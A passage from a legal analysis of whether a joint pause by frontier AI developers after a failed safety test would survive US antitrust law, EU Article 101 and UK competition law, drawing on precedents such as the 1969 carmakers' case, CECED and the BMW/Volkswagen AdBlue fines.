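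The developers would therefore rely on the rule for ancillary restraints. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court in *Buist*, applied it in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). Two agencies were working together to supply hospitals with travelling nurses, and one had promised not to recruit the other's staff. The court judged the promise under the rule of reason because the promise served a separate, legitimate collaboration and was reasonably necessary to it. Without it, the agency that demanded the promise would have risked losing its employees to its partner. A pause would need a similar link to the testing programme. If the developers could run the tests equally well without the pause, the court would treat the pause as a bare output restriction.

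In 2003, a federal appeals court in Ohio held a deal to delay a drug launch per se illegal. The maker of a heart drug had agreed to pay a rival $40 million a year to keep its cheaper copy off the market. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court put such payments under the rule of reason when they settle a patent dispute, because a valid patent might have kept the copy off the market anyway. So an agreement to delay a launch is not always per se illegal, but AI developers have no patent dispute to settle and no existing right to keep one another's models off the market.

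### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

The closest precedent on delayed innovation never went to trial. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce exhaust fumes. The companies had shared their pollution-control patents without royalties since 1955, supposedly to bring clean technology to market faster. According to the Department, they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others.

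One alleged delay concerned California, which made a device compulsory once it had approved at least two versions. The Department said that in early 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices from outside companies, so controls became compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own devices in time for the 1966 models.

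The carmakers settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls. They had to license their existing patents to anyone free of charge. For a time, they could make joint statements to regulators about emission standards only if the regulator agreed. Several cities and states wanted a trial, partly because a judgment would have helped them sue for damages, but the Supreme Court let the settlement stand.

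A consent decree binds only the companies that accept it, and no court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law or whether the per se rule applied. But the case shows that the Justice Department was willing to treat a joint delay in new technology as a restraint of trade, even though the companies had not fixed prices and had begun with a respectable programme of joint research.

Developers would object that the carmakers delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas a pause would delay one that threatens it. That difference would help them with a jury, but it is less clear that it would help their legal argument, because section 1 protects competition to develop products whether or not those products make people safer.

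The carmakers' case also points to a danger in safety agreements. Buyers gained little from a cleaner exhaust on their own car, so competition alone gave carmakers only a weak reason to install one. But a company that did so anyway could have shown regulators that the technology worked. AI developers would repeat the conduct the Department alleged if they agreed not to adopt stricter safeguards than their shared protocol requires, but not if they agreed only on minimum safeguards.

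### Whether a court can count safety as a benefit

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The developers then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder measure would have worked. A judge may shorten the inquiry if the harm is obvious. Three developers with most of the frontier market would struggle to argue that withholding their newest models had no effect on competition, so the case would probably depend on their justification.

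The association in *National Society of Professional Engineers* had barred its members from quoting a price until a client had chosen one of them. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Anyone who thought the policy wrong for a particular industry had to ask Congress to change it, so the Court did not consider whether price competition would make buildings and bridges less safe.

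The Court took the same approach in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to see them before paying for treatment. The dentists said that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would refuse to pay for necessary care. The Court applied the rule of reason and still ruled against the dentists. It rejected the argument that customers must be denied information because they might use it to make dangerous choices, and it noted that the dentists had not proved the danger anyway. It also saw no need for a detailed market study, since the refusal had plainly deprived insurers of something they wanted.

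Together, these decisions seem to rule out the most natural defence of a pause, that competition makes AI too dangerous. Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But unsafe engineering also endangers people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is very different, and a judge might find that impossible to ignore, but the reasoning in *Professional Engineers* did not depend on scale.

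Developers would do better to argue that safety improves competition. One version of this argument is that safety is part of a product's quality. A company that lets an AI agent run its accounts wants to know that the agent will not attack other computers, but may be unable to check this itself. The Supreme Court showed some sympathy for similar reasoning in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). Dentists had restricted one another's advertising, and the Court refused to condemn the restrictions on the basis of a brief inquiry alone, because patients find it hard to judge claims about dental care and the rules might have prevented deception. This reasoning supports a common safety test much more than a pause, since customers who are told that a model has failed the test can decide for themselves whether to wait.

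The more ambitious version of the argument is that, as in *NCAA*, there would be no market without some joint restraint. One disaster could lead governments to ban frontier models or frighten customers away from all of them, including those of careful developers. On this view, a short pause protects the supply of AI over the following years. The argument has the right legal form, because the claimed benefit is more output later, but its factual basis is weak. Developers have been selling frontier models for years without a joint pause, so they would need evidence that the market is at risk now, and their own sales figures would be evidence against that.

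Two appeal court decisions give developers some hope. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), the Ninth Circuit upheld a league rule that barred players with sight in only one eye. The court accepted that the rule's main purpose was safety and found its effect on competition negligible. The engineers' case had already been decided, so the court could have taken a different view. But a hockey league needs rules, and excluding one player hardly reduces the supply of hockey, whereas a frontier pause withholds the developers' main product.

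In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered an agreement among leading universities to base financial aid only on need. The trial judge had dismissed the universities' social aims as irrelevant. The appeals court ordered a fuller inquiry, partly because the agreement might have improved the quality of education and given poorer students more choice. Developers could cite the ruling to argue that a public purpose can count if it also benefits customers. The case settled before any court decided whether the benefits were enough to justify the agreement.

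A trial judge who wanted to uphold a carefully limited pause could find support in these cases, but the developers would probably lose. The Supreme Court has never accepted public safety as a reason for competitors to withhold a product, and it has twice rejected a similar argument. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Court again told a defendant with social objectives to take them to Congress.

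### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme can operate in four ways, which Felstead assesses separately. In order of legal risk, from lowest to highest, they are:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying the law |
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer's own decision, under public pressure | Low, unless there is a hidden understanding |
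| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tests every model and triggers the pauses | Substantial, but a court might apply the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, with a serious chance of per se illegality |

The difference in risk between voluntary pausing and the other private versions depends on what happens after a failed test. If the developer announces the failure publicly, each rival can decide for itself what to do. If it tells only its rivals, and they repeatedly stop within days, a plaintiff will say they have an understanding. Alaga and Schuett's scheme creates a further problem because it also stops developers from publishing related research, which is another way they compete.

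Felstead considers the auditor version more defensible than a direct contract, provided that the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. Those features do make it less likely that the developers are using the scheme to protect sales. The separate contracts, however, offer less legal protection than they appear to. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer had persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict what they sold to discount clubs. Each would do so only if its rivals did the same, and the appeals court in Chicago upheld a finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another through the retailer. Developers that sign identical contracts with an auditor, each on the understanding that the others will sign too, would be in much the same position.

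### Clause 3 under section 1

Clause 3 of the sample accord is an agreement to pause, so it belongs in the riskiest group. Its one advantage over a bare promise to stop is that it operates alongside a shared test. A judge would probably consider its two parts separately.

The first half requires a developer to delay releasing its own model for 60 days after a failed test. The developers could argue that a test means little if a company can fail it and release the model the next day. The requirement has a reasonable chance of qualifying as an ancillary restraint, although the plaintiff would ask why publishing the result was not enough.

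The second half, which makes the other developers hold back comparable models, is much weaker. It can delay a model that has already passed the test, and a milder measure could address each of the developers' reasons for the delay. If they fear that the test missed the same fault in a rival's model, the rival could retest for that fault and release the model as soon as it passes. If they fear that a developer would test its own model too leniently to avoid losing sales, an independent laboratory could run the tests.

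Those alternatives suggest that the testing programme does not need the second half of the clause, which exposes that half to the per se rule. If the judge applies the rule of reason instead, the plaintiff can use the same alternatives to defeat the developers' justification. A court could go either way on the per se question, since no American court has ruled on a pause that depends on a safety test. But on current case law, the developers would probably lose under the rule of reason too, unless they could show that the wait benefited customers and not only the public.

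## Can safety justify a joint pause under EU law?

A US court would probably refuse to count public safety in favour of a joint pause. Developers have a better chance with a safety argument under EU law, through the individual exemption in Article 101(3). But the exemption has four conditions, and clause 3 of the sample accord, as drafted, would probably fail at least one.

Hua and Belfield analysed AI cooperation under the same rules in 2021 and thought it need not raise serious competition concerns if companies structured it carefully. They wrote before the European Commission first fined companies solely for limiting technical development, and before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed a separate defence based on the public interest. The AI Act was still a proposal. However, the Commission has since become more open to agreements that protect the environment, and developers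 can argue that agreements to protect people from dangerous AI deserve the same treatment.

### Whether a pause restricts competition by object

Article 101(1) expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Clause 3 fits that description easily, since a hold on release limits production and a hold on training would limit technical development.

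If the pause is a restriction by object, the developers break the rule by signing, even if no model ever fails the test. Hua and Belfield add that companies can infringe Article 101 through a partial or conditional agreement while they are still negotiating the final one.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Revised Horizontal Regime*, the Court of Justice interprets the category of restrictions by object narrowly, and the Commission accepts this. To decide whether an agreement falls into that category, a court looks at its terms, aims, and economic and legal context. The developers could argue that authorities have no experience of pauses that depend on a safety test, and that a 60-day hold on a few models is very different from an ordinary cartel.

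*Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) makes that argument difficult. Ireland had far more beef slaughtering capacity than it needed, and a study for the government and the industry recommended reducing it. The ten main processors agreed to cut capacity by a quarter, with some of them closing and the others compensating them. The Court of Justice held that this was a restriction by object. An agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim, and the companies have to raise that aim under Article 101(3). A court would probably treat a joint pause for safety the same way.

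Calling the pause an ancillary restraint would help the developers even less in the EU than in the United States. In *MasterCard v Commission* (2014), the Court held that a restriction does not qualify merely because the main project would be harder or less profitable without it. The developers could run a shared test and publish the results without holding back any models, so even a rule that each developer must delay its own model if it fails the test might not qualify.

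### The four conditions for an exemption

Under Article 101(3), the developers would have to prove that the pause:

1. improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
2. gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit
3. imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving it
4. does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products

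The Commission has exempted some categories of agreement in advance, including joint research, but these exemptions would not help the three developers. The research exemption generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and it excludes most agreements that limit output or sales. The developers would therefore have to prove that their particular agreement qualifies for an exemption.

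### The washing-machine agreement

The best precedent for the developers concerns CECED, the European association of household-appliance makers. In 1997 its members agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. On the EU energy label's scale of A to G, they would drop classes E, F and G after 1997 and most of class D after 1999. The participating companies held about 90% of the market at first and more than 95% once others had joined.

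The European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object. Its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish text of the decision, explains that companies already concentrating on efficient machines could be certain that rivals would not offer less efficient ones. Buyers also lost choice, since 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995 would disappear, though those models accounted for only 10–11% of machines sold in 1997.

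The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement. Upgrading an inefficient machine added between €6.30 and €60 to the cost of making it, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that the reduction in power station pollution would be worth more than seven times the increase in purchase costs to society, and said that this would give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

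The Commission considered three milder measures. An industry-wide efficiency target might have failed because powerful retailers could have kept ordering cheap, inefficient machines. Information campaigns would not have been enough, because buyers do not take account of pollution that affects other people. The EU's ecolabel rewarded the best machines but did not take the worst off the market. The agreement also left the companies free to compete on price, brand and technical features, and to choose how to reach the required efficiency.

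The exemption lasted until the agreement expired at the end of 2001. Lawyers usually date the decision to 1999, as the Official Journal does. But the decision cites a regulation published in June of that year, and CECED gives the date as 24 January 2000.

The Commission treated several similar agreements favourably. In 2000 it approved a plan by about twenty makers of electric motors to halve their sales of inefficient models by 2003. It decided that the plan did not restrict competition, according to Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors* (2000). European Sources Online records that the Commission later closed its examination of agreements on dishwashers and water heaters because their energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions on competition.

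All these agreements phased out old products when better ones were already on sale. Clause 3 would delay the newest products, and customers would have no equivalent for two months.

### The fines for BMW and Volkswagen

In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of about €875 million over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The facts resemble those of the 1969 case against American carmakers. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, with its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about systems that spray a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go further between refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and exchanged sensitive information about expected AdBlue consumption.

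The Commission objected that the companies had the technology to do better than the law required and had agreed not to compete on doing so. It did not decide whether the cars met the legal emission limits. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was the first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. BMW thought the reduction was too small for such a new theory.

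Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €372 million. Daimler would have paid about €727 million but was not fined because it had reported the cartel, though it can still face claims for damages. The prospect of immunity would also weaken a secret understanding between AI developers, because the first to report it could avoid the fine. A published agreement such as the sample accord contains nothing secret to report.

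The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the head of its competition department, lists eight kinds of cooperation between the carmakers that he saw no reason to investigate further. For instance, the carmakers could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each remained free to demand more. They could also agree on a common position about future laws, provided they did not use the discussions to coordinate their conduct in the market.

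The washing-machine makers had set a minimum standard that each remained free to exceed, while the German carmakers had in effect set a maximum. The first half of clause 3, which requires a developer to hold back its own failed model, resembles the washing-machine agreement. The second half also delays rival models that have passed, so, like the carmakers' agreement, it limits how quickly developers can improve their products. Developers would answer, as they would to the American precedent, that a pause delays a dangerous technology rather than a protective one. That difference would matter under Article 101(3), but it probably would not stop the Commission from finding a restriction by object.

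### Sustainability agreements and AI safety

The European Commission's most detailed guidance on agreements with a public purpose is the sustainability chapter of its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which replaced the guidelines Hua and Belfield had relied on. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) points out that the Commission now accepts that companies may need to cooperate to "cure" a market failure that public policy and regulation have not solved. The Commission also recognises that a company may hesitate to act first if its rivals can take advantage of its investment. Both points are close to the arguments for a coordinated pause.

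The chapter does not mention AI safety, but its concept of sustainability covers social aims such as human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment. A developer could therefore argue that preventing an attack on a power grid qualifies. Whether the Commission accepts that label matters little, because the chapter mainly explains how the ordinary four conditions apply. If cleaner air can count as a benefit under those conditions, fewer cyberattacks probably can too.

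The chapter also describes agreements that are unlikely to fall under Article 101(1). According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*, one category covers restrictions whose only aim is to ensure compliance with legally binding international treaties. No treaty yet prohibits companies from releasing models that fail a safety test. If governments concluded one, developers could rely on this category by analogy for agreements to comply with the treaty.

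The guidelines are stricter about whose benefits count than the Commission was in CECED. Copenhagen Economics' *Clearing the air?* stresses that the benefits must outweigh the costs to "the relevant consumers", meaning those who buy the products that the agreement affects. The Commission accepts collective benefits, which reach consumers as members of the public, but only if the relevant consumers belong to the group that benefits or substantially overlap with it. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. The benefit of growing cotton with less water and fewer chemicals would probably not count, because the European shoppers who pay more for the cotton may live far from the fields.

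### Applying the four conditions to clause 3

Suppose again that the first developer's model can help someone attack a power grid. Preventing such an attack plausibly counts as economic progress, since a long blackout would stop much of the economy. The developers would need evidence that the model substantially helps attackers, that the hold makes an attack less likely, and that the safeguards would improve in the meantime. Hua and Belfield note that companies must show how likely and how large each benefit is, and how and when it will arise.

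The fixed 60-day period weakens the developers' case, which would be stronger if they had to use the time to investigate and repair the fault together. Hua and Belfield say efficiency gains are most likely when companies combine different skills and assets, but developers that only stop work at the same time combine neither. According to Law360, the Commission's competition chief has argued that competition mitigates risk, so the Commission may also need persuading that a pause reduces danger at all.

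The condition about consumers depends on whose benefit the Commission counts. Suppose an attack would cost the EU's 450 million people €100 billion, spread evenly, and the hold reduces its probability by one percentage point. The expected benefit is €1 billion, or about €2.20 per person. Suppose also that 90 million people in the EU pay €20 a month for frontier AI, and the hold makes the service worth 10% less to them for two months. Each subscriber loses €4, or €360 million in total. The expected benefit to the whole population exceeds this loss, but each subscriber loses more than they gain.

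The benefit to society is almost three times the cost, but each subscriber gains only €2.20 in safety for a loss of €4, so the hold would fail under the 2023 guidelines. It might pass under the reasoning in CECED, where the Commission counted the benefit to society as a whole. Relying on that older reasoning would be risky for developers, because the Commission has moved away from it and the Court of Justice has not clearly endorsed it.

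If the hold reduced the risk by two percentage points, the subscribers would gain about €4.40 each and the agreement would pass on either approach. But nobody can measure the probability of such an attack that precisely. For a danger that could kill millions, even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth more than two months of better software, and the main dispute would be whether the reduction was real. The developers would need results from outside evaluators, evidence from past incidents and a method chosen before they knew whose model would fail.

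The indispensability condition distinguishes more clearly between the parts of clause 3. The developers have a good argument for holding back the failed model itself. CECED supports them against the objection that publishing the test result would be enough. The Commission rejected a similar suggestion in that case because buyers ignore harm to others. A customer who wants a powerful model has little reason to avoid one that also helps somebody else attack an electricity grid. The developers would still have to explain why they could not release the model with that ability disabled, or only to trusted customers.

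Holding back rivals' models is much harder to justify because, as in the United States, the availability of milder measures (a retest and an independent laboratory) weakens the case for it. A shorter hold that ended as soon as each rival passed the retest would be easier to justify.

The developers could probably meet the remaining condition if pauses were rare. They would still compete on price, speed and service for the models already on sale. In CECED the companies held over 95% of the market and competition survived, and the 2023 guidelines allow a temporary loss of competition that has no lasting effect. But clause 3 does not limit the number of holds. If each developer had one failure a year at a different time, the three holds would last 180 days in total, or about half the year. The developer that had the failure could also use each hold to catch up, which would be a lasting effect.

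The first half of clause 3 therefore has a realistic chance of an exemption if the developer must repair the model and has no milder option. The second half would probably fail because it is not indispensable, even if the Commission accepted all the developers' evidence about danger.

### The public-interest route

EU courts have sometimes upheld restrictive rules without using Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban could limit production and technical development, but held that it did not infringe the competition rules because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and their clients' secrets safe.

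The *Wouters* approach would suit AI developers because they would not have to show that the benefits to their customers outweighed the harm. Hua and Belfield mention it as an alternative to the exemption but note that the Dutch bar's rule had a public-law character, unlike a contract between companies. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court extended the approach to a private body, after two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspension under the Olympic movement's anti-doping rules. The Court accepted fair sport and athletes' health as legitimate aims and found that the swimmers had not shown the rules to be excessive.

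In the closest case about public safety, *API* (2014), the Court rejected the safety justification. Italian law let a body made up mainly of industry representatives set minimum costs for road haulage, supposedly to stop price competition from leading hauliers to neglect safety. The Court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim, but it found no adequate link between the minimum costs and safer roads, and pointed to better measures, such as limits on speed and drivers' working hours. Developers would need to show a much closer link between the pause and the danger.

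In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court ruled out this justification for the most serious restrictions. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, required their approval for any new competition, had no clear and objective criteria for giving it, and threatened clubs and players that took part without it. The Court held that such rules restricted competition by object, and that such restrictions can be justified only under Article 101(3). A month later, it applied the same limit outside sport, in a case about minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers.

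Whether clause 3 is a restriction by object therefore determines both what the Commission has to prove and which defence the developers can use. If it is, they can no longer use *Wouters* and must show a net benefit to consumers. If it isn't, they could argue that the pause is a necessary and proportionate way to protect the public. FIFA and UEFA went wrong by having uncontrolled discretion, and three companies that decide among themselves whose models are comparable would have a similar problem. Giving that decision to an independent body with published criteria would help the developers' case.

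### Guidance letters from the Commission

The washing-machine makers notified the Commission of their agreement and received a binding exemption. The EU abolished this notification system in 2004, and companies now assess their own agreements. Under a notice revised in October 2022, they can still ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter if their question is new or unresolved and the answer would be useful more widely. ICC's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023) notes that the Commission did not want the letters to bring back the notification system.

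In July 2025 the Commission issued two such letters. One concerned port-terminal operators, led by APM Terminals, that wanted to jointly buy battery-electric equipment for moving containers. The other concerned carmakers and a supplier that wanted to jointly negotiate licences to patents used in connected cars. The Commission was favourable in both cases, subject to safeguards such as limits on the information the companies could exchange.

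These letters show that the Commission will discuss cooperation between competitors before it starts. But both groups wanted to buy something, and neither proposed to withhold a product. A request about clause 3 would also depend on disputed facts about how dangerous a model is, and the Commission bases its letters on what applicants tell it and does not investigate. It could therefore comment more easily on the shared test or the procedure for a pause than on whether a particular pause was justified.

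A favourable letter would not bind national authorities or courts, so customers could still sue. The Commission would normally not fine companies that had relied on the letter in good faith, if they had described the facts accurately.

The Commission has a stronger instrument in Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003. Acting only on its own initiative, it can formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires this. National authorities and courts could not contradict that decision. The Commission appears never to have used this power, but an agreement about a danger to the whole of Europe would be a reasonable first case.

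### The AI Act and its code of practice

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that Europe had already made much of Amodei's September plan law in August 2025. That is fair for risk assessment and outside evaluation, but not for the antitrust waiver. Since that month the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. According to its recitals, the Act does not affect the prohibitions in competition law. EU lawmakers have since revised the Act to simplify its rules, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The revision does not seem to have added an exemption for safety agreements.

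Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promise to assess each model's risks and not to proceed if those risks are unacceptable. Each company defines its own risk levels and decides for itself whether to proceed, so a delay that the code requires involves no agreement between rivals.

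The protection ends when the companies coordinate those decisions. The code's safety chapter recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, which would help developers defend clause 1 of the accord. It does not require a signatory to delay a safe model because a rival's model has failed. Because the code leaves developers free to decide this for themselves, under *Ladbroke Racing* they would be responsible for agreeing to such a delay.

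The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers that held back models on the Commission's orders would not need an exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the rules faced their first enforcement test in October 2026, over incidents at AI labs.

Active enforcement would make a private pause harder to justify. Under the 2023 guidelines, companies generally cannot call an agreement indispensable if the law already requires each of them to achieve the same aim, unless cooperation would achieve it faster or more cheaply. The developers' best remaining argument would be speed, since a company can stop a release within hours while the Commission may need weeks to decide. That argument supports a short hold until the Commission has decided, but not a fixed 60-day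 pause.

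## What UK law adds: broader public benefits and ministerial exclusion orders

Under the EU guidelines, clause 3 of the sample accord could fail because the people who pay for AI would lose more than they gained, even if the public as a whole gained much more than it lost. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) no longer limits the comparison to paying customers for one kind of agreement, those that combat climate change. UK ministers can also exclude an agreement from the competition rules by order. They did this for supermarkets in March 2020, nine days after announcing the plan.

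### Where UK law differs from EU law

The Chapter I prohibition on restrictive agreements in the *Competition Act 1998* and the individual exemption in section 9 follow Article 101 almost word for word. UK courts still generally follow EU judgments from before the end of 2020, so *Beef Industry Development Society* would count against a joint pause in the UK too. Later EU judgments, such as *European Superleague Company* (2023), do not bind them. That judgment closed the public-interest defence to restrictions by object in EU law, but developers could still try it in the UK. UK courts may also depart from the older EU cases for certain reasons, such as the development of new forms of economic activity, and frontier AI is an obvious candidate.

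Other differences make UK law harsher. Since January 2025 the prohibition has covered agreements carried out entirely abroad, if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect in the UK. An agreement between three American developers to delay a model worldwide would probably meet that test. The UK also has a criminal cartel offence, which EU law lacks. Individuals who arrange for competitors to limit supply can go to prison for up to five years, but they commit no offence if the companies publish the details in an official gazette before carrying out the arrangement. Signatories of the sample accord have no reason to keep it secret, so they should publish it there.

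### Counting benefits to the whole public

The CMA's Green Agreements Guidance, published in October 2023, explains how competitors may cooperate on environmental aims. Like the European Commission, the CMA normally counts only the share of a wider benefit that reaches the product's buyers. For climate change agreements, it instead considers the "totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers" (quoted in Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*, 2023). Rosenboom (2024) calls this approach exceptionally broad compared with the Commission's.

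The CMA's *Draft Sustainability Guidance document*, issued for consultation in February 2023, gives the example of delivery companies that agree to switch to electric vehicles. Suppose the switch costs their customers £30 million a year and cuts emissions by an amount worth £50 million to people in the UK, but only 40% of those people use the deliveries. The normal approach counts only the customers' £20 million share of the benefit, which is less than their £30 million cost, so the agreement fails. The climate approach counts the full £50 million, so the agreement satisfies this part of the exemption.

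The CMA worried that the normal approach would have "perverse and harmful effects". A company might want to switch to cleaner energy but hold back because it would lose business to rivals that did not switch. The draft calls climate change "a special category of threat" because of the size of the risk, public concern, and UK governments' binding commitments. Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* says the final guidance kept those reasons.

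The legal basis for the climate approach is open to challenge. In *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a benefit to one group of consumers cannot make up for harm to a different group. The CMA answers that the groups in that case, retailers and cardholders, were essentially separate, whereas everyone who pays more for a greener product also benefits from a more stable climate. That is a fair distinction, but it does not show that these customers benefit enough to cover their loss, which a court might still require.

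### Whether catastrophic AI risk fits the climate reasoning

Much of the CMA's argument would apply to AI almost unchanged. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to rivals, just as a company that pays for cleaner energy does. The draft refers to damage that becomes immeasurable once the climate passes a tipping point, and publishing a dangerous model's weights is similarly irreversible. Subscribers who wait for a delayed model are also among the people the delay protects. If the CMA counted benefits to everyone, the hold in the earlier European example would easily pass this part of the test.

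The main difficulty is that AI safety has no binding target. Under the draft, companies should show that the benefits of their agreement are in line with legal requirements or well-established national or international targets. For climate agreements, they can point to the UK's legal duty, set by Parliament, to reach net zero emissions by 2050. For AI, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and has not defined which risks are acceptable. Three developers that relied on the climate reasoning would therefore be choosing the target themselves.

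That could change if governments agreed on capabilities that no company should release. A pause that enforced the agreed limit would look much more like a climate agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to establish common standards for increasingly capable AI systems, and will seek international agreement before it legislates at home.

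The benefits are also hard to measure. The draft suggests using carbon prices, such as those in the UK's emissions trading scheme, to convert a cut in emissions into pounds, but there is no comparable price for a cut in the probability of a catastrophe. The CMA does not always require precise figures, and it can accept an agreement whose benefits obviously outweigh a small harm. A two-week delay to a model that can demonstrably help amateurs make a virus might qualify, but a 60-day hold on three companies' best models would need better evidence.

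Only benefits to UK consumers count, even under the climate approach. If a model could attack American power grids but not British ones, UK subscribers would lose two months of better service and the UK public would gain very little. Developers would need to show that the danger reached the UK, which is easier to show for an engineered virus than for a flaw in one country's equipment.

The CMA has already considered whether to extend its approach to other threats. Responding to its draft guidance, Holmes (2023), a competition lawyer writing with the environmental charity ClientEarth, asked the CMA to cover "other systemic existential threats such as biodiversity loss". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued that the CMA's reasons applied equally to pollution and biodiversity threats with worldwide impact. However, the consumer group Which?, in *CMA consultation on draft guidance*, supported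 a more permissive regime for climate change only and warned against weakening competition law in ways that harm consumers.

The CMA limited the exception to climate change. If an agreement also has other environmental aims, only its climate aspects get the generous treatment, as the law firm Travers Smith explains. Biodiversity is left out even though governments have set international targets for it, so the CMA is unlikely to include AI without a new policy decision. There is a good case for making that decision, because AI developers are at least as reluctant to act first as companies that run delivery vans. Until the CMA makes it, developers should assume that the normal approach applies.

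A change of approach would also leave the rest of the exemption unchanged. The draft says that companies that forbid one another to operate outside a standard must show what this achieves beyond a voluntary standard. Developers can probably explain why a model that fails the test should stay off the market, but, as in the EU, they would have trouble explaining why a rival's model must wait after passing it. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a summary of the final text, lists agreements that limit innovation among those very likely to be unlawful.

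### Early advice and comfort on fines

The guidance comes with an "open-door policy". Companies planning an environmental agreement assess it themselves, then take the doubtful points to the CMA, ideally while they can still change the plan. The CMA may suggest adjustments and expects to publish a summary of the proposal and its assessment. Under the draft, the CMA will not fine companies for an agreement they discussed with it in advance if it raised no concerns or they dealt with those it raised. They lose this protection if they withheld information that would have made a material difference. The CMA's *Submission guide* adds that it may decline a request.

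By January 2026 the CMA had published four pieces of advice, all broadly favourable:

- In 2023 the Fairtrade Foundation asked about longer supply contracts between UK grocers and producers of bananas, coffee and cocoa. The CMA thought them unlikely to raise competition concerns, according to Ropes & Gray's *Fairtrade is trading fairly to promote sustainable farming practices*.
- In March 2024 it considered a plan by the conservation charity WWF-UK for leading supermarkets to commit jointly to getting more suppliers to set net zero targets. It did not expect to take action, but the supermarkets must return if suppliers give them credible evidence of significant problems (HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes informal guidance on WWF-UK climate change agreement* (2024) sets out the terms).
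- In March 2025 the Builders Merchants Federation wanted to recommend a single company to measure the environmental impact of the industry's supply chains. The CMA again expected to take no action, as MLex's *UK builders' merchants get UK guidance on green sustainability cooperation* (2025) reported. The Federation appears to have revised its proposal after talking to the CMA, according to Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on environmental cooperation in the UK*.
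- In January 2026 the CMA cleared the framework of a scheme through which businesses jointly pay for regenerative farming, subject to conditions. The CMA's *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme* left the businesses to assess the individual purchases and sales themselves, and Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs* asked whether this was a missed opportunity.

The builders' merchants' proposal is the most useful precedent for AI developers. The merchants also wanted an industry to rely on one outside assessor, which helps the case for clause 1 of the accord. None of the four proposals kept a product off the market, so they offer little support for clause 3.

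The CMA's open-door policy is for environmental agreements, so AI developers cannot use it, but the CMA could create a similar one for them. Its general advice on collaboration already points businesses to special guidance on the environment, higher education and combination therapies, which are medicines that patients take together, often from rival drug companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority released guidance on collaborating with other businesses*. In 2023 the CMA said it would not prioritise investigating those companies if they negotiated in a specified way. It could make a similar statement about AI safety tests and warnings without changing any law.

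### Exclusion orders in the pandemic

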